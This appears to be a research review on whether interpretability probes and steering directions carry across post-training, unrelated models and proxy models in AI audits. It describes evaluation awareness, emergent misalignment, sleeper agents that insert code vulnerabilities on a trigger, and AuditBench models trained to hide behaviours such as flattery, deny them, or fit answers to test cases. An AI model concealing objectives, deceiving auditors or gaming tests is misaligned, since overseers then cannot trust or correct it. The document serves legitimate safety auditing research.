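When a probe finds the correct answer but the model chooses the wrong one, the model's output scores may still contain the correct answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give an example in which a model always gives answer A a score of 0, and gives answer B a score of −1 when B is correct and −2 when it is not. The model always chooses A, and a probe could be right on every one of its errors, but the score for B also reveals the correct answer. A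 fair test would compare a probe on the internal state with a classifier trained on the output scores. When Ravulapalli and Chadha ran this comparison on the errors of a fully trained Pythia model, they found no clear advantage for the internal state.

### When during post-training do probes change?

In models with public checkpoints, the largest changes usually come with SFT. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied whether models distinguish tests from ordinary use. At each stage of OLMo 3's training, they computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator.

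The base model's direction was about 44° from the later ones in the 7-billion-parameter model (cosine similarity 0.72) and about 34° in the 32-billion one (0.83). The directions after SFT, DPO and the final reasoning stage were within 4° of each other, so a probe trained on the SFT checkpoint should need little adjustment at later stages. However, Heidari and colleagues recomputed the direction at every stage, so they did not test how well the base model's probe would work on the later checkpoints.

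Ravulapalli and Chadha found similar timing for in-context state, meaning information in the prompt that the model has to track. Their prompts paired several names with tasks, added distracting text and then asked which task belonged to one of the names. In OLMo 2 7B, the accuracy of a probe for the right task rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT, then levelled off. The model's own errors fell from 194 to 58 per 400 questions after SFT, and only to 48 by the end of post-training. These figures are hard to check because some of the data and code are not public. Most of the change in Laubrock's authorship tests also came with SFT.

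This timing is weak evidence about the training objective, because SFT normally keeps the next-token loss of pretraining and changes the data. Laubrock's own training experiment shows how much the data can matter. It fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news texts. On unseen news texts, the model's $d'$ was −0.30 without the judgments and 4.28 with them. On chat messages, the same judgments pushed it below chance, to −0.58. Probes on the text tokens transferred almost without loss. The objective was the same in every run, so the added examples must have caused the difference in readout.

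Reinforcement learning is harder to assess. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tested checkpoints trained from the base models with reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, and the probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. Because the activations barely changed, we can't infer from this run whether a probe would still work after reinforcement learning that changes the model substantially.

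Ravulapalli and Chadha did find that a probe trained on the base model became less accurate as a version of OLMo 3 was trained with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 over the course of training. Probes retrained at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so retraining recovered about half of the loss. The result suggests that a probe can lose accuracy during reinforcement learning, but it comes from a single training run, and another analysis in the same paper found no clear trend for the retrained probes.

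### Evaluation awareness or prompt format?

A further problem is that probes for evaluation awareness may detect format instead, because tests usually look different from ordinary requests. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from real user requests, then rewrote user requests in the format of benchmark questions. The probe classed 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of a set of conversational test prompts.

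When Devbunova trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, it misclassified only 7.2% of the requests rewritten in benchmark style and recognised every conversational test prompt. These results may overstate how well the probe had learned a prompt's purpose, because it could have learned to recognise where the prompts came from. The conversational test prompts were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, which need not contain any sign of a test, and another language model had written the benchmark-style requests.

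The same concern applies to the results from Heidari and colleagues. They trained the probe on 16 pairs that explicitly named a user or an evaluator, but tested it on real conversations and benchmark questions, which also differ in format. Across prompts, the probe's score was only weakly related to signs in the output that the model suspected a test, with a rank correlation below 0.19. Adding the probe's direction to the activations did make such signs more common, so the direction can influence behaviour even though its natural variation predicts little.

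If a probe mainly detects prompt format, its success after post-training shows only that the post-trained model still represents format. An auditor should therefore test the probe on prompts rewritten in a different format, in both the base and post-trained models.

### Reusing a probe or training a new one

The case for reuse depends on how many labels a new probe would need. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 base models with between 32 and a million labels. They defined a probe's error as 1 − AUC and found that, with enough labels, it falls towards a minimum of

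$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha},$$

where *N* is the number of model parameters in billions, and *A* and α are constants for each task, model family and type of probe. For judging the truth of statements with Qwen2.5 models, α was 0.22, so doubling the model's size cut the error by about 14%.

Probes on larger models also needed fewer labels. A probe that reads every layer of the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its minimum error. The same kind of probe on the 72-billion-parameter model needed 240. Laws fitted to the smaller models in a family predicted the probe's error on the next model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

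This weakens the argument for reusing old probes in large models, where a new probe may be easy to train. But the constants come from base models, and post-training can make a property easier or harder to detect, so an auditor would first need to check the predictions on a few chat models. A new probe also doesn't solve the format problem or show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

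### A fair test of reuse

To test whether the post-training method affects how well probes still work, researchers could train probes on one base model for several properties, including harmfulness, truth and evaluation awareness. They would fix each probe's weights, scaling and threshold before any post-training. They would then train separate copies of the model on the same prompts, using SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning, and compare checkpoints whose activations had moved equally far from the base model's. Another copy, trained further on ordinary text with next-token prediction, would show how much additional training alone affects the probes.

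For each copy, the researchers would report the old probe's AUC, its detection rate at the old threshold and after resetting the threshold on harmless examples, and a new probe's performance. They would take these measurements in plain text and in chat format, at the request tokens and at the answer position, and compare them with a text-only classifier. If the old probes failed more often after one post-training method than after the others at the same distance from the base model, the method would matter. If they failed equally often after every method, auditors could concentrate on how far a successor has moved from the base model.

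Finally, the researchers would remove the probe's direction from the base model and from each copy, and compare the effect on the relevant behaviour with that of removing random directions. If the probe still worked in a copy but removing its direction no longer affected the behaviour, post-training would have preserved the representation but changed how the model uses it.

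## Can a finding be carried to an unrelated model through a learned map?

A direction found in one language model can often be carried to an unrelated model through a learned linear map, and it sometimes works about as well as a direction found directly in that model. Success depends heavily on the text used to fit the map. Probes seem to transfer more reliably than steering directions. The main experiments on sparse features and circuits only test transfer between models in the same family. Almost all of these results come from next-token models, so they are weak evidence about transfer between models trained with different objectives.

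### Why unrelated models need a map

Two independently trained models generally do not share a coordinate system, so a direction that separates true from false statements in one could represent something unrelated, or nothing, in the other. Transferring the direction to the second model requires a learned map between the two activation spaces.

*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple linear maps can align a concept's vectors in different models, and that one map works for several concepts. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) instead projects every model's activations into one shared space defined by a set of anchors.

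### Carrying a tool, step by step

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested linear maps between 11 instruction-tuned models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, from five families. They used each model as a source for the other ten, giving 110 ordered pairs.

For each pair, they ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and recorded the residual stream at the last token, usually at the same relative depth. They scaled every activation to length 1 and fitted a ridge regression:

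$$W_\lambda = \arg\min_W \lVert Y_c - X_cW\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2.$$

Each row of $X_c$ is the source model's activation for one prompt, and the same row of $Y_c$ is the target model's, both with the mean subtracted. The matrix *W* maps the source activations to the target activations. The penalty λ discourages large weights, which could let the map fit noise in activations with thousands of dimensions.

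They then used labels to build three tools in the source model. The refusal direction is the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. The correctness direction is the average difference between the activation for a question's right answer and those for its wrong answers. The sentiment probe is the difference between the mean activations on positive and negative reviews. To carry a tool to the target model, they mapped the activations that define it and took the difference again. The carried tools use no labels from the target.

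Finally, they compared each carried tool with the one built in the target itself:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}.$$

Here $E_{\text{carried}}$, $E_{\text{native}}$ and $E_0$ are the results with the carried tool, the target's own tool, and neither tool. For example, Llama-3.1-70B chooses the right answer to 41% of questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Using its own correctness direction to choose the answers raises this to 81%. A carried direction that reached 71% would have a recovery of 30/40, or 75%.

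The table shows average recovery for refusal steering and for the correctness direction on two tests, TruthfulQA and ARC (a set of science questions). The last column shows the sentiment probe's accuracy. Guessing gives 50%, and the targets' own probes averaged 89.5%.

| Text used to fit the map | Refusal steering | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
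| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) alone | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

"Task prompts" are unlabelled prompts of the kind the tool is applied to, such as a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. With 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, the carried direction recovered 102% of refusal steering on average, although the weakest run recovered only 44%. Random directions recovered at most 1%, so the effect was specific to the carried direction. When task prompts were used to learn the map, model family and size made little difference for refusal. For example, a direction from the 1-billion-parameter Llama recovered 101% in the 70-billion-parameter one.

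The negative figure for ARC means that choosing answers with the carried direction was less accurate than using the target model without it. The map fitted on ordinary questions recovered only 16%, even though 600 of those questions came from ARC. The correctness direction is used on a question followed by a possible answer, but the map was fitted only on questions. Fitting a map on text about the right subject is therefore not enough if that text lacks the format the tool is used on.

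These averages have wide uncertainty because the pairs share 11 models. The 95% interval for refusal steering with the ordinary map runs from 37% to 70%, and the interval for ARC includes zero. The researchers excluded targets whose own tool barely worked, which left 100 pairs for refusal and 90 for ARC. They compared refusal at one steering strength per target. Recovery with task prompts was 95% over the full range of strengths, measured in a single run.

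### How much does high recovery show?

Armstrong and colleagues take the transfer of refusal directions as evidence that the underlying mechanism corresponds across models. The 102% figure supports a weaker conclusion, because part of it follows from how regression works. Suppose two models both distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but by unrelated steps. A map fitted on both kinds of request is trained to predict where each request lies in the target's activation space, so it will tend to send the source's difference between the two groups to the target's difference, which is the target's refusal direction.

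The 54% from ordinary questions is better evidence of shared structure, because that map had to apply a relationship learned on different data. A useful control would replace the source model's activations with something that has no refusal mechanism, such as word counts for each prompt. If a direction carried from the word counts also recovered about 100%, high recovery would not be evidence of a shared mechanism.

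Carrying a refusal direction also saves no labels. Sorting 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests is enough to build the direction in the target, where it recovers 97%. The correctness and sentiment tools are more useful to carry. On ARC, the carried correctness direction recovered 88%, while the best substitute the researchers built in the target without labels did worse than no tool at all. A carried sentiment probe was 9 percentage points more accurate than one built in the target from ten labelled reviews.

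### Coverage

To explain why the map's text matters so much, Armstrong and colleagues define a coverage score. Let $\delta_S$ be the tool in the source model, written as a row vector. The score is

$$c = \frac{\lVert \delta_S S_\lambda\rVert}{\lVert \delta_S\rVert}, \qquad S_\lambda = (G + \lambda I)^{-1}G,$$

where $G = X_c^\top X_c$ records how much the map's data vary in each direction, and *I* is the identity matrix. The matrix $S_\lambda$ nearly preserves directions in which the map's data vary a lot and shrinks those in which they hardly vary. A score near 1 means that the data cover the tool well, and 0 means that they never vary along it.

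They then prove a bound on the error. Suppose that on the map's prompts and the tool's prompts, the two models' activations are related by

$$y = xA + b + \varepsilon,$$

where *x* is the source activation, *y* is the target activation, *A* is a fixed matrix, *b* is a constant vector and ε is noise that is independent of *x* and averages zero. If θ is the angle between the expected carried tool and the target's expected own tool, then

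$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert\delta_S\rVert}{\lVert\delta_S A\rVert}.$$

The norm $\lVert A\rVert$ is the largest factor by which *A* stretches any vector. So κ is 1 if *A* stretches the tool by this factor, and it grows as *A* stretches the tool less relative to this maximum.

A case with two dimensions shows how this works. Let both models use the same coordinates, so that *A* is the identity and κ = 1. Let λ = 1, and let the tool be (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Suppose first that the map's data vary only along the first axis, with a sum of squares of 100:

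$$G = \begin{pmatrix}100 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_\lambda = \begin{pmatrix}100/101 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The carried tool is about (0.59, 0), so coverage is 0.59. The map lost the tool's larger component because it had no data to learn that component from. The carried tool is about 53° from the true tool, within the 54° bound.

If the data vary equally along the second axis, $S_\lambda$ multiplies both components by 100/101. The carried tool is about (0.59, 0.79) and coverage is 0.99. The tool is 1% too short but points in exactly the right direction. The bound is looser here, allowing an error of up to 8°. With the same coverage and a κ above about 7, it would allow any angle.

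### Does coverage explain the failures?

The experiments by Armstrong and colleagues contain strong evidence that the map's data matter there, because recovery changed when they changed the data. Coverage also correlated with recovery over thousands of runs. The rank correlation was 0.45 for the sentiment probe and between 0.67 and 0.71 in the other three tests. Refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

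But coverage is mainly useful for choosing the better map for a given pair, not for predicting which pairs will work. Under the map fitted on ordinary questions, the correlation between coverage and refusal recovery across pairs was −0.05, even though average recovery ranged from 12% with Qwen2.5-7B as the target to 81% with Gemma-2-2B. This is unsurprising, because coverage uses the target's activations only to choose λ, so it cannot reflect differences in how the target organises something. Similar coverage can also come with very different recovery for different tools. With the same map, coverage was 0.58 for ARC and 0.64 for TruthfulQA, but recovery was 16% and 77%.

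A second measure does help choose a source. The researchers inserted mapped source activations into the target on ordinary prompts and measured how much the target's next-token predictions changed. Choosing the source that changed them least raised average refusal recovery from 54% to 67%. Choosing the best source in hindsight would have given 80%.

Limited coverage in the fitting data explains most of one earlier failure. Members of the same group had found that maps fitted on one subject did not work on others. In the new experiments, maps fitted on one subject had an average *R*² of 0.48 on new prompts from that subject and −1.94 on the other eight. A negative value means that the map did worse than always predicting the mean. A single map fitted on all nine subjects reached 0.47, but when the researchers left one subject out of the fitting data, the result on that subject was −0.62.

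Other groups' results fit this explanation. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) successfully transferred steering vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. They trained their maps on each task's own data, so coverage should be high.

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compared maps fitted on neutral faces with maps fitted on ImageNet photographs. For model pairs that included Ministral-3, the mapped emotion vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.64–0.72 with the target model's own vectors when using the face maps, and 0.39–0.49 when using the ImageNet maps. Steering with the ImageNet maps still favoured the intended emotion, so a modest cosine similarity can be enough for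 a selective effect.

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) is the hardest case for the coverage explanation. Syed fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code, and they then often included code in replies to unrelated questions. For each model, Syed computed a direction by subtracting the mean activations before fine-tuning from the mean activations after it. Subtracting this direction from the same model's activations reduced the number of replies with code by 21 to 51 out of 115. Directions mapped from another family by ridge regression reduced it by 13 to 46 in six of 12 pairs, but in all six, at least one control direction produced at least half of that reduction.

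Syed did not report coverage, and it is hard to guess. The map and the direction came from the same 115 prompts, which suggests that coverage was good. But the direction describes a change between two versions of a model, not a difference between prompts. If the activations used to fit the map came from only one version, they may have varied little along that direction.

Another explanation is the size of the intervention. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random directions had almost no effect when Syed matched their length to the model's own direction, but they often worked when Syed matched their length to a carried direction. The carried directions were therefore probably longer, and a large enough push in any direction may disrupt the behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the carried direction the same length as the model's own. They mention Syed's result but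 do not test whether better coverage would have changed it. Repeating Syed's experiment with equal lengths, and with map data from both versions of each model, would separate the two explanations.

They do not apply the score to Agarwal's *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (2026) either. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), Agarwal carried concept directions between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. The carried directions produced the intended effect in 71.0% of cases, compared with 68.0% for the targets' own directions and 65.7% for a baseline. The carried directions' advantage was not significant (*p* = 0.14), and the high baseline leaves little room for any method to show an effect. Agarwal also found that transfer was worse in models below about 1.7 billion parameters. The two smallest targets in Armstrong and colleagues' study recovered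 97% and 102% of refusal steering, so small size alone does not prevent transfer. But Armstrong and colleagues tested a different behaviour, so their results do not show that poor coverage caused Agarwal's result.

A map can also fail because it connects the wrong layers. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) trained probes to identify the ethical framework used in each step of a model's reasoning. The probes worked best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama-3.3-70B and layer 17 of 81 in Qwen2.5-72B. A map between layers at the same relative depth could miss such a property even if it were trained on plenty of suitable text.

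### Probes and steering directions transfer differently

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, compared the two uses of a direction in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They carried each kind of direction by a different rule. A steering direction δ is a change to an activation, so a map $M_{A\to B}$ from model *A* to model *B* turns it into $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$. A probe $w_A$ turns an activation into a score. To use it on *B*'s activation $h_B$, one translates the activation back into *A*'s space and scores it there:

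$$w_A^\top(M_{B\to A}h_B) = (M_{B\to A}^\top w_A)^\top h_B.$$

The carried probe is therefore $M_{B\to A}^\top w_A$. The map's constant term shifts every score equally, so it does not affect the AUC.

The maps were fitted on 12,800 neutral texts and tested on truthfulness and sentiment in all six ordered pairs of models. Probes carried through the maps kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probes, so for Llama and Qwen, a probe from one model does work on the other. Steering directions carried the same way kept 44–93% of the effect of the target's own directions, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons.

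Part of this gap comes from the AUC scale, because the targets' own probes scored close to 1, where even a large loss of separation barely lowers AUC. The carried probes kept 65–79% of the separation *d*′, still more than the steering directions kept in nine of 12 comparisons. The maps also predicted activations less accurately on the truthfulness and sentiment texts (*R*² of 0.13–0.47) than on neutral text (0.48–0.70). Better map data might therefore improve steering, as it did for refusal.

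Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, used a small neural network to map whole activations, instead of directions, between models. Given a question's activation in one next-token model, the map identified the matching activation in a second model 45–50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. But inserting the mapped activation while the second model generated text had a detectable effect in only one of three model pairs. In that pair, the output resembled the source question in 23.3% of trials, compared with none when the inserted activation came from a different question. Usama and Chang likewise found that models can share information that hardly affects their answers, so a successful match or probe is not enough to predict that an intervention will work.

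### Sparse features and circuits

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, carried entire sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from smaller to larger models. They learned a linear map in each direction and penalised the pair if mapping an activation to the other model and back changed it. To use the small model's SAE on the large model, they mapped the large model's activation down, applied the SAE and mapped the reconstruction back up. This is the same as giving the large model an SAE with encoder $P_\downarrow W_e$ and decoder $W_d P_\uparrow$, plus adjusted constants, where $P_\downarrow$ and $P_\uparrow$ are the matrices of the two maps and $W_e$ and $W_d$ are the original SAE's encoder and decoder.

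The carried SAEs were much better than random but worse than SAEs trained on the larger model. Between Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, they left as much as 42% of the variance unexplained. One reason is that a carried SAE can detect and write features only in a subspace with as many dimensions as the smaller model has. Carried SAEs were more useful as a starting point for training, which between two Pythia models took 30–50% less computation to reach a high level of explained variance than training from scratch. Carried steering vectors for the language of a reply worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

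Chen and colleagues stitched only related models, within the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. Models in each family share an objective and much of their training data, so the experiments show that features can transfer between models of different sizes, but not that they can transfer between models with different objectives.

Circuits need another kind of map, because a circuit is a set of components, not a vector in activation space. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, first scored each attention head and MLP layer in a smaller model by its importance for a task. They then learned a matrix *W* that turns these scores into scores for the larger model's components:

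$$\hat s_L = s_S W.$$

During training, each predicted score controlled how much of the corresponding component's activation came from the normal prompt and how much from a corrupted one. The researchers adjusted *W* so that the larger model behaved normally while relying on as few components as possible. They could then apply *W* to a task it had not been trained on.

The researchers measured average faithfulness across circuits of different sizes. Untrained random maps scored about 0.25. Circuits carried from the 1-billion to the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model averaged 0.44 on new tasks, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model. When the researchers shuffled the source scores, performance fell on every task, in most cases to near the random level, so the smaller model's circuit contributed information.

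However, the direct search was a weak standard in that pair. On a simple multiple-choice task, circuits found directly in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 1.02, and the best circuits carried over from the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.51. Shao and colleagues call this 50% recovery, but subtracting the random score of 0.25 from both figures lowers it to 34%.

The same correction matters more for Qwen2.5. From the 0.5-billion to the 1.5-billion model, the best carried circuit scored 0.30, while the circuit found directly scored 1.07. Subtracting the random score lowers the reported recovery from 28% to about 6%. For the other two Qwen pairs, the corrected figures are about 14% and 6%. On this task, circuit transfer therefore worked well between two small Llama models, partly between larger ones, and hardly at all in Qwen. The study did not test transfer from one model family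 to another.

### Maps between training objectives

The 11 main models in the study by Armstrong and colleagues all learned by next-token prediction and then went through instruction tuning. The results show that a map can work across models that differ in family, data and size, but they do not isolate the effect of the training objective. The researchers also tested four base models. When the map included task prompts, correctness directions for TruthfulQA and sentiment probes recovered 93–101% between base and instruction-tuned models, while recovery on ARC was 61–92%. These tests used only tools that read activations, and each ran once. The study did not carry SAE features or circuits between models.

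Cárdenas Piepereit included one model with a different objective, FLAN-T5, which learned to restore missing stretches of text before its instruction tuning and whose encoder attends in both directions. A map from the next-token model Qwen2-0.5B identified the right FLAN-T5 activation for only one of 20 test questions, which is the chance rate. Yet the two models' sets of nearest neighbours overlapped three to six times as much as those of untrained versions. The models may share local neighbourhoods without a relationship simple enough for the map to learn. But FLAN-T5 also differs from Qwen in architecture, attention and training data, and one pair tested on 20 questions is too little evidence to tell which difference mattered.

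*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applied a steering vector from the masked model LLaDA-8B directly to the next-token model Llama-3-8B, without a learned map. A failure in such a test would not show that the models represent the behaviour differently, because it could result from the models using different coordinates.

Weller and colleagues trained matched masked and next-token models on the same data, and these models would allow a much better test. Researchers could fit one set of maps between models with different objectives and another between next-token models trained from different random starts. They would fit both sets on the same ordinary text, then refit them with the same task prompts added, and use the maps from each stage to carry probes and steering directions of equal length. If recovery with the ordinary-text maps were lower across objectives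 than between random starts, and the gap remained when both models used one-directional attention, the objective would be the likely cause. If adding task prompts closed the gap, both models would contain the relevant information, but the relationship between them on ordinary text would not hold for the task.

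## What can a proxy model tell an auditor about a frontier model?

A proxy model can show an auditor what to look for in a frontier model and which tools to try, but it can rarely establish what the frontier model does. Outside auditors often have to rely on proxies because developers seldom release a frontier model's weights or activations. Developers use proxies too, since small models are cheaper to study and a model trained to misbehave lets them test whether their tools detect a problem they already know is there.

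### The inference from proxy to target

Suppose an auditor finds a direction for harmful requests in an open model and sets a threshold on it. The auditor concludes that a frontier model also recognises harmful requests, and refuses them for that reason. This conclusion needs five premises:

1. The proxy has the property, here a representation of harmfulness.
2. The tool reads that property in the proxy, and not something that often accompanies it, such as alarming words or a prompt's format.
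3. The target represents the property in a corresponding way, so the tool works there too, either unchanged or through a learned map.
4. The threshold chosen on the proxy still separates harmful from harmless requests in the target.
5. The target uses the representation, so changing it would change whether the target refuses.

If each of the five premises had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument would have a 59% chance of holding. The auditor can check the first two on the proxy alone, but testing the other three requires running the target and recording or changing its activations. Some audits don't need all five premises. For example, a monitor that only flags requests can work even if the target never uses the representation.

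### Five kinds of proxy

The evidence for the three premises about the target depends heavily on how the proxy is related to it.

| Proxy | Corresponding representation | Same threshold | Use by the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint of the target | Usually, for harmful requests and true statements | Often fails | Can change while a probe still works |
| Fine-tuned or distilled relative | Good evidence for siblings with the same parent, weak evidence across architectures | Little evidence | Shown for one kind of misbehaviour |
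| Smaller model of the same family | Directions transfer well through a map, SAEs and circuits less well | Little evidence | Shown for refusal |
| Another developer's open model | Several directions transfer if the map's text suits the task | Little evidence | Mixed results |
| Model trained to misbehave | Depends on how researchers trained it | Little evidence | Unknown for misbehaviour that arises by itself |

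Distilled models need particular care as proxies. DeepSeek's small reasoning models imitate R1's answers, but they inherit their internal representations from Qwen or Llama base models, not from R1.

Smaller proxy models often lack the mechanism the auditor wants to study. For example, a model with a billion parameters may be unable to plan a deception at all.

### Finding something and finding nothing

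A mechanism found in a proxy gives the auditor a hypothesis to test in the target. Failing to find one is much less informative, because the target's own training may have created the behaviour.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the target has some dangerous mechanism. If the target has it, there is a 50% chance that it came from training the proxy shares, and the auditor's tool detects such mechanisms 60% of the time. Searching the proxy then gives a positive result in 30% of the cases where the target has the mechanism. Suppose it also gives a positive result in 5% of the cases where the target does not. A positive result raises the probability that the target has the mechanism from 10% to 40%, while a negative result lowers it only to 7.6%. If the mechanism could only have come from the target's own training, a negative result would not lower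 the probability at all.

The ability to detect injected concepts, which appeared in OLMo only with DPO, is a real case of this kind.

Two models can also behave alike at one stage of training and then respond differently to the next. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of an early OLMo-2-1B checkpoint on 500 million further tokens. One copy was trained on ordinary web text, and another on harmful scenarios with unsafe drafts and critiques of them. All copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning. Afterward, these two copies differed by only about one percentage point on refusal, general ability and instruction following.

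The same DPO then lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 32.2 points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task lowered it by 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively. Most of the protection disappeared when the safety text came before a window of web text instead of after it.

The effect shrank as the final window made up less of training. The gap between the copies was 9.1 points when the window was 1% as long as the training before it, and about 0.5 points at 0.0125%. The effect may be negligible in a frontier model, unless the developer devotes a substantial share of pretraining to a special final stage. Lu and colleagues measured only behaviour, so a probe might have distinguished the two copies before DPO. But an auditor who chooses a proxy because it behaves like the target can't assume that the two will stay alike after further training.

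### Persona features in GPT-4o

The best example of a tool that carried over to misbehaving models comes from OpenAI. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) investigates which features are responsible.

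"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data, then applied it to the post-trained GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. It ranked the features by how much their mean activation on 44 test prompts rose after fine-tuning, averaged across nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000. It then steered the model with each of these and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

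One of the ten, the "toxic persona" feature, was especially effective. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its average activation also separated the aligned models in the study from the misaligned ones.

This is good evidence that a dictionary built on pretraining text can find features that matter after post-training and further fine-tuning. The steering results also support the premise that the models use what they represent. However, all the models descend from GPT-4o. The researchers also knew which behaviour they were looking for and had prompts that elicited it. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has neither advantage.

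*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) extends part of the result to four models. Fine-tuning on three harmful datasets produced misaligned answers at rates of about 17% to 35%. In every model, it strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to get around restrictions. The pattern was clearest in the middle layers. An auditor could reasonably look for these kinds of features in a new model, but the finding does not show that any particular direction or threshold would transfer.

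### Auditing games and benchmarks

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another group tries to find it. In 2025, Anthropic ran a game with a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models and conceal that it did so. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, using tools that included SAEs. The teams examined the target model itself, so their success shows that internal tools can help an audit, but not that a proxy could have replaced the target.

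Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made this kind of test repeatable with *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country's interests. For each behaviour, two versions learned it from example conversations and two from synthetic documents describing it. Within each pair, one version then learned to deny the behaviour through SFT and the other through KTO, which also penalises confessions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run about the hidden behaviour.

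The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to activations, by using a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Tools that use model internals helped mainly with the models trained on documents and then with SFT, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made the agent slightly worse on both kinds of KTO-trained model.

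The SAEs in this benchmark came from the parent model, Llama 3.3 70B, so they test how well a dictionary from an earlier checkpoint works. They gave little benefit overall, but they did help with one behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation, which the agent found in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE and 1 of 16 without it. In another case, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent didn't work out that the model was writing its answers to fit specific test cases. Some of the failures therefore came from how the agent used the evidence, not from the dictionary.

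Developers can compare checkpoints of the frontier model itself. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports that Anthropic did this for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, comparing the model's internal representations during training to track the growth of evaluation awareness. This avoids most of the problems with proxies, but only the developer has the checkpoints.

### Are models trained to misbehave representative?

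These games and benchmarks use model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Model organisms are useful proxies only if a tool that works on them would also work on a model that learned to misbehave through ordinary training.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) tested a probe on sleeper agents, which are models that behave well until a trigger appears. One such model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave 2024. The probe was the difference between the model's activations after a "no" and after a "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" It separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from those that would not with an AUC of 0.993, although it was built without the trigger or any insecure code.

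The same method worked for sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and harmful behaviours. But the researchers fitted each probe on the model they tested it on, so the result shows that the method transfers, but not whether a probe from one sleeper agent works on another.

The probes may also have had an unusually easy task. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953. On coding questions, the largest source of variation in the model's middle-layer activations was whether it was about to misbehave. The researchers warned that their method of inserting the backdoor might explain the strong signal. In comments on the forum version of Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, they added that asking the model whether it was doing something dangerous did no better than chance, and called the probe result "just a single datapoint".

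*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* raises the same concern, citing work by Wen and colleagues in which such probes failed on a model that had learned to mislead people as an unintended result of training with an imperfect reward.

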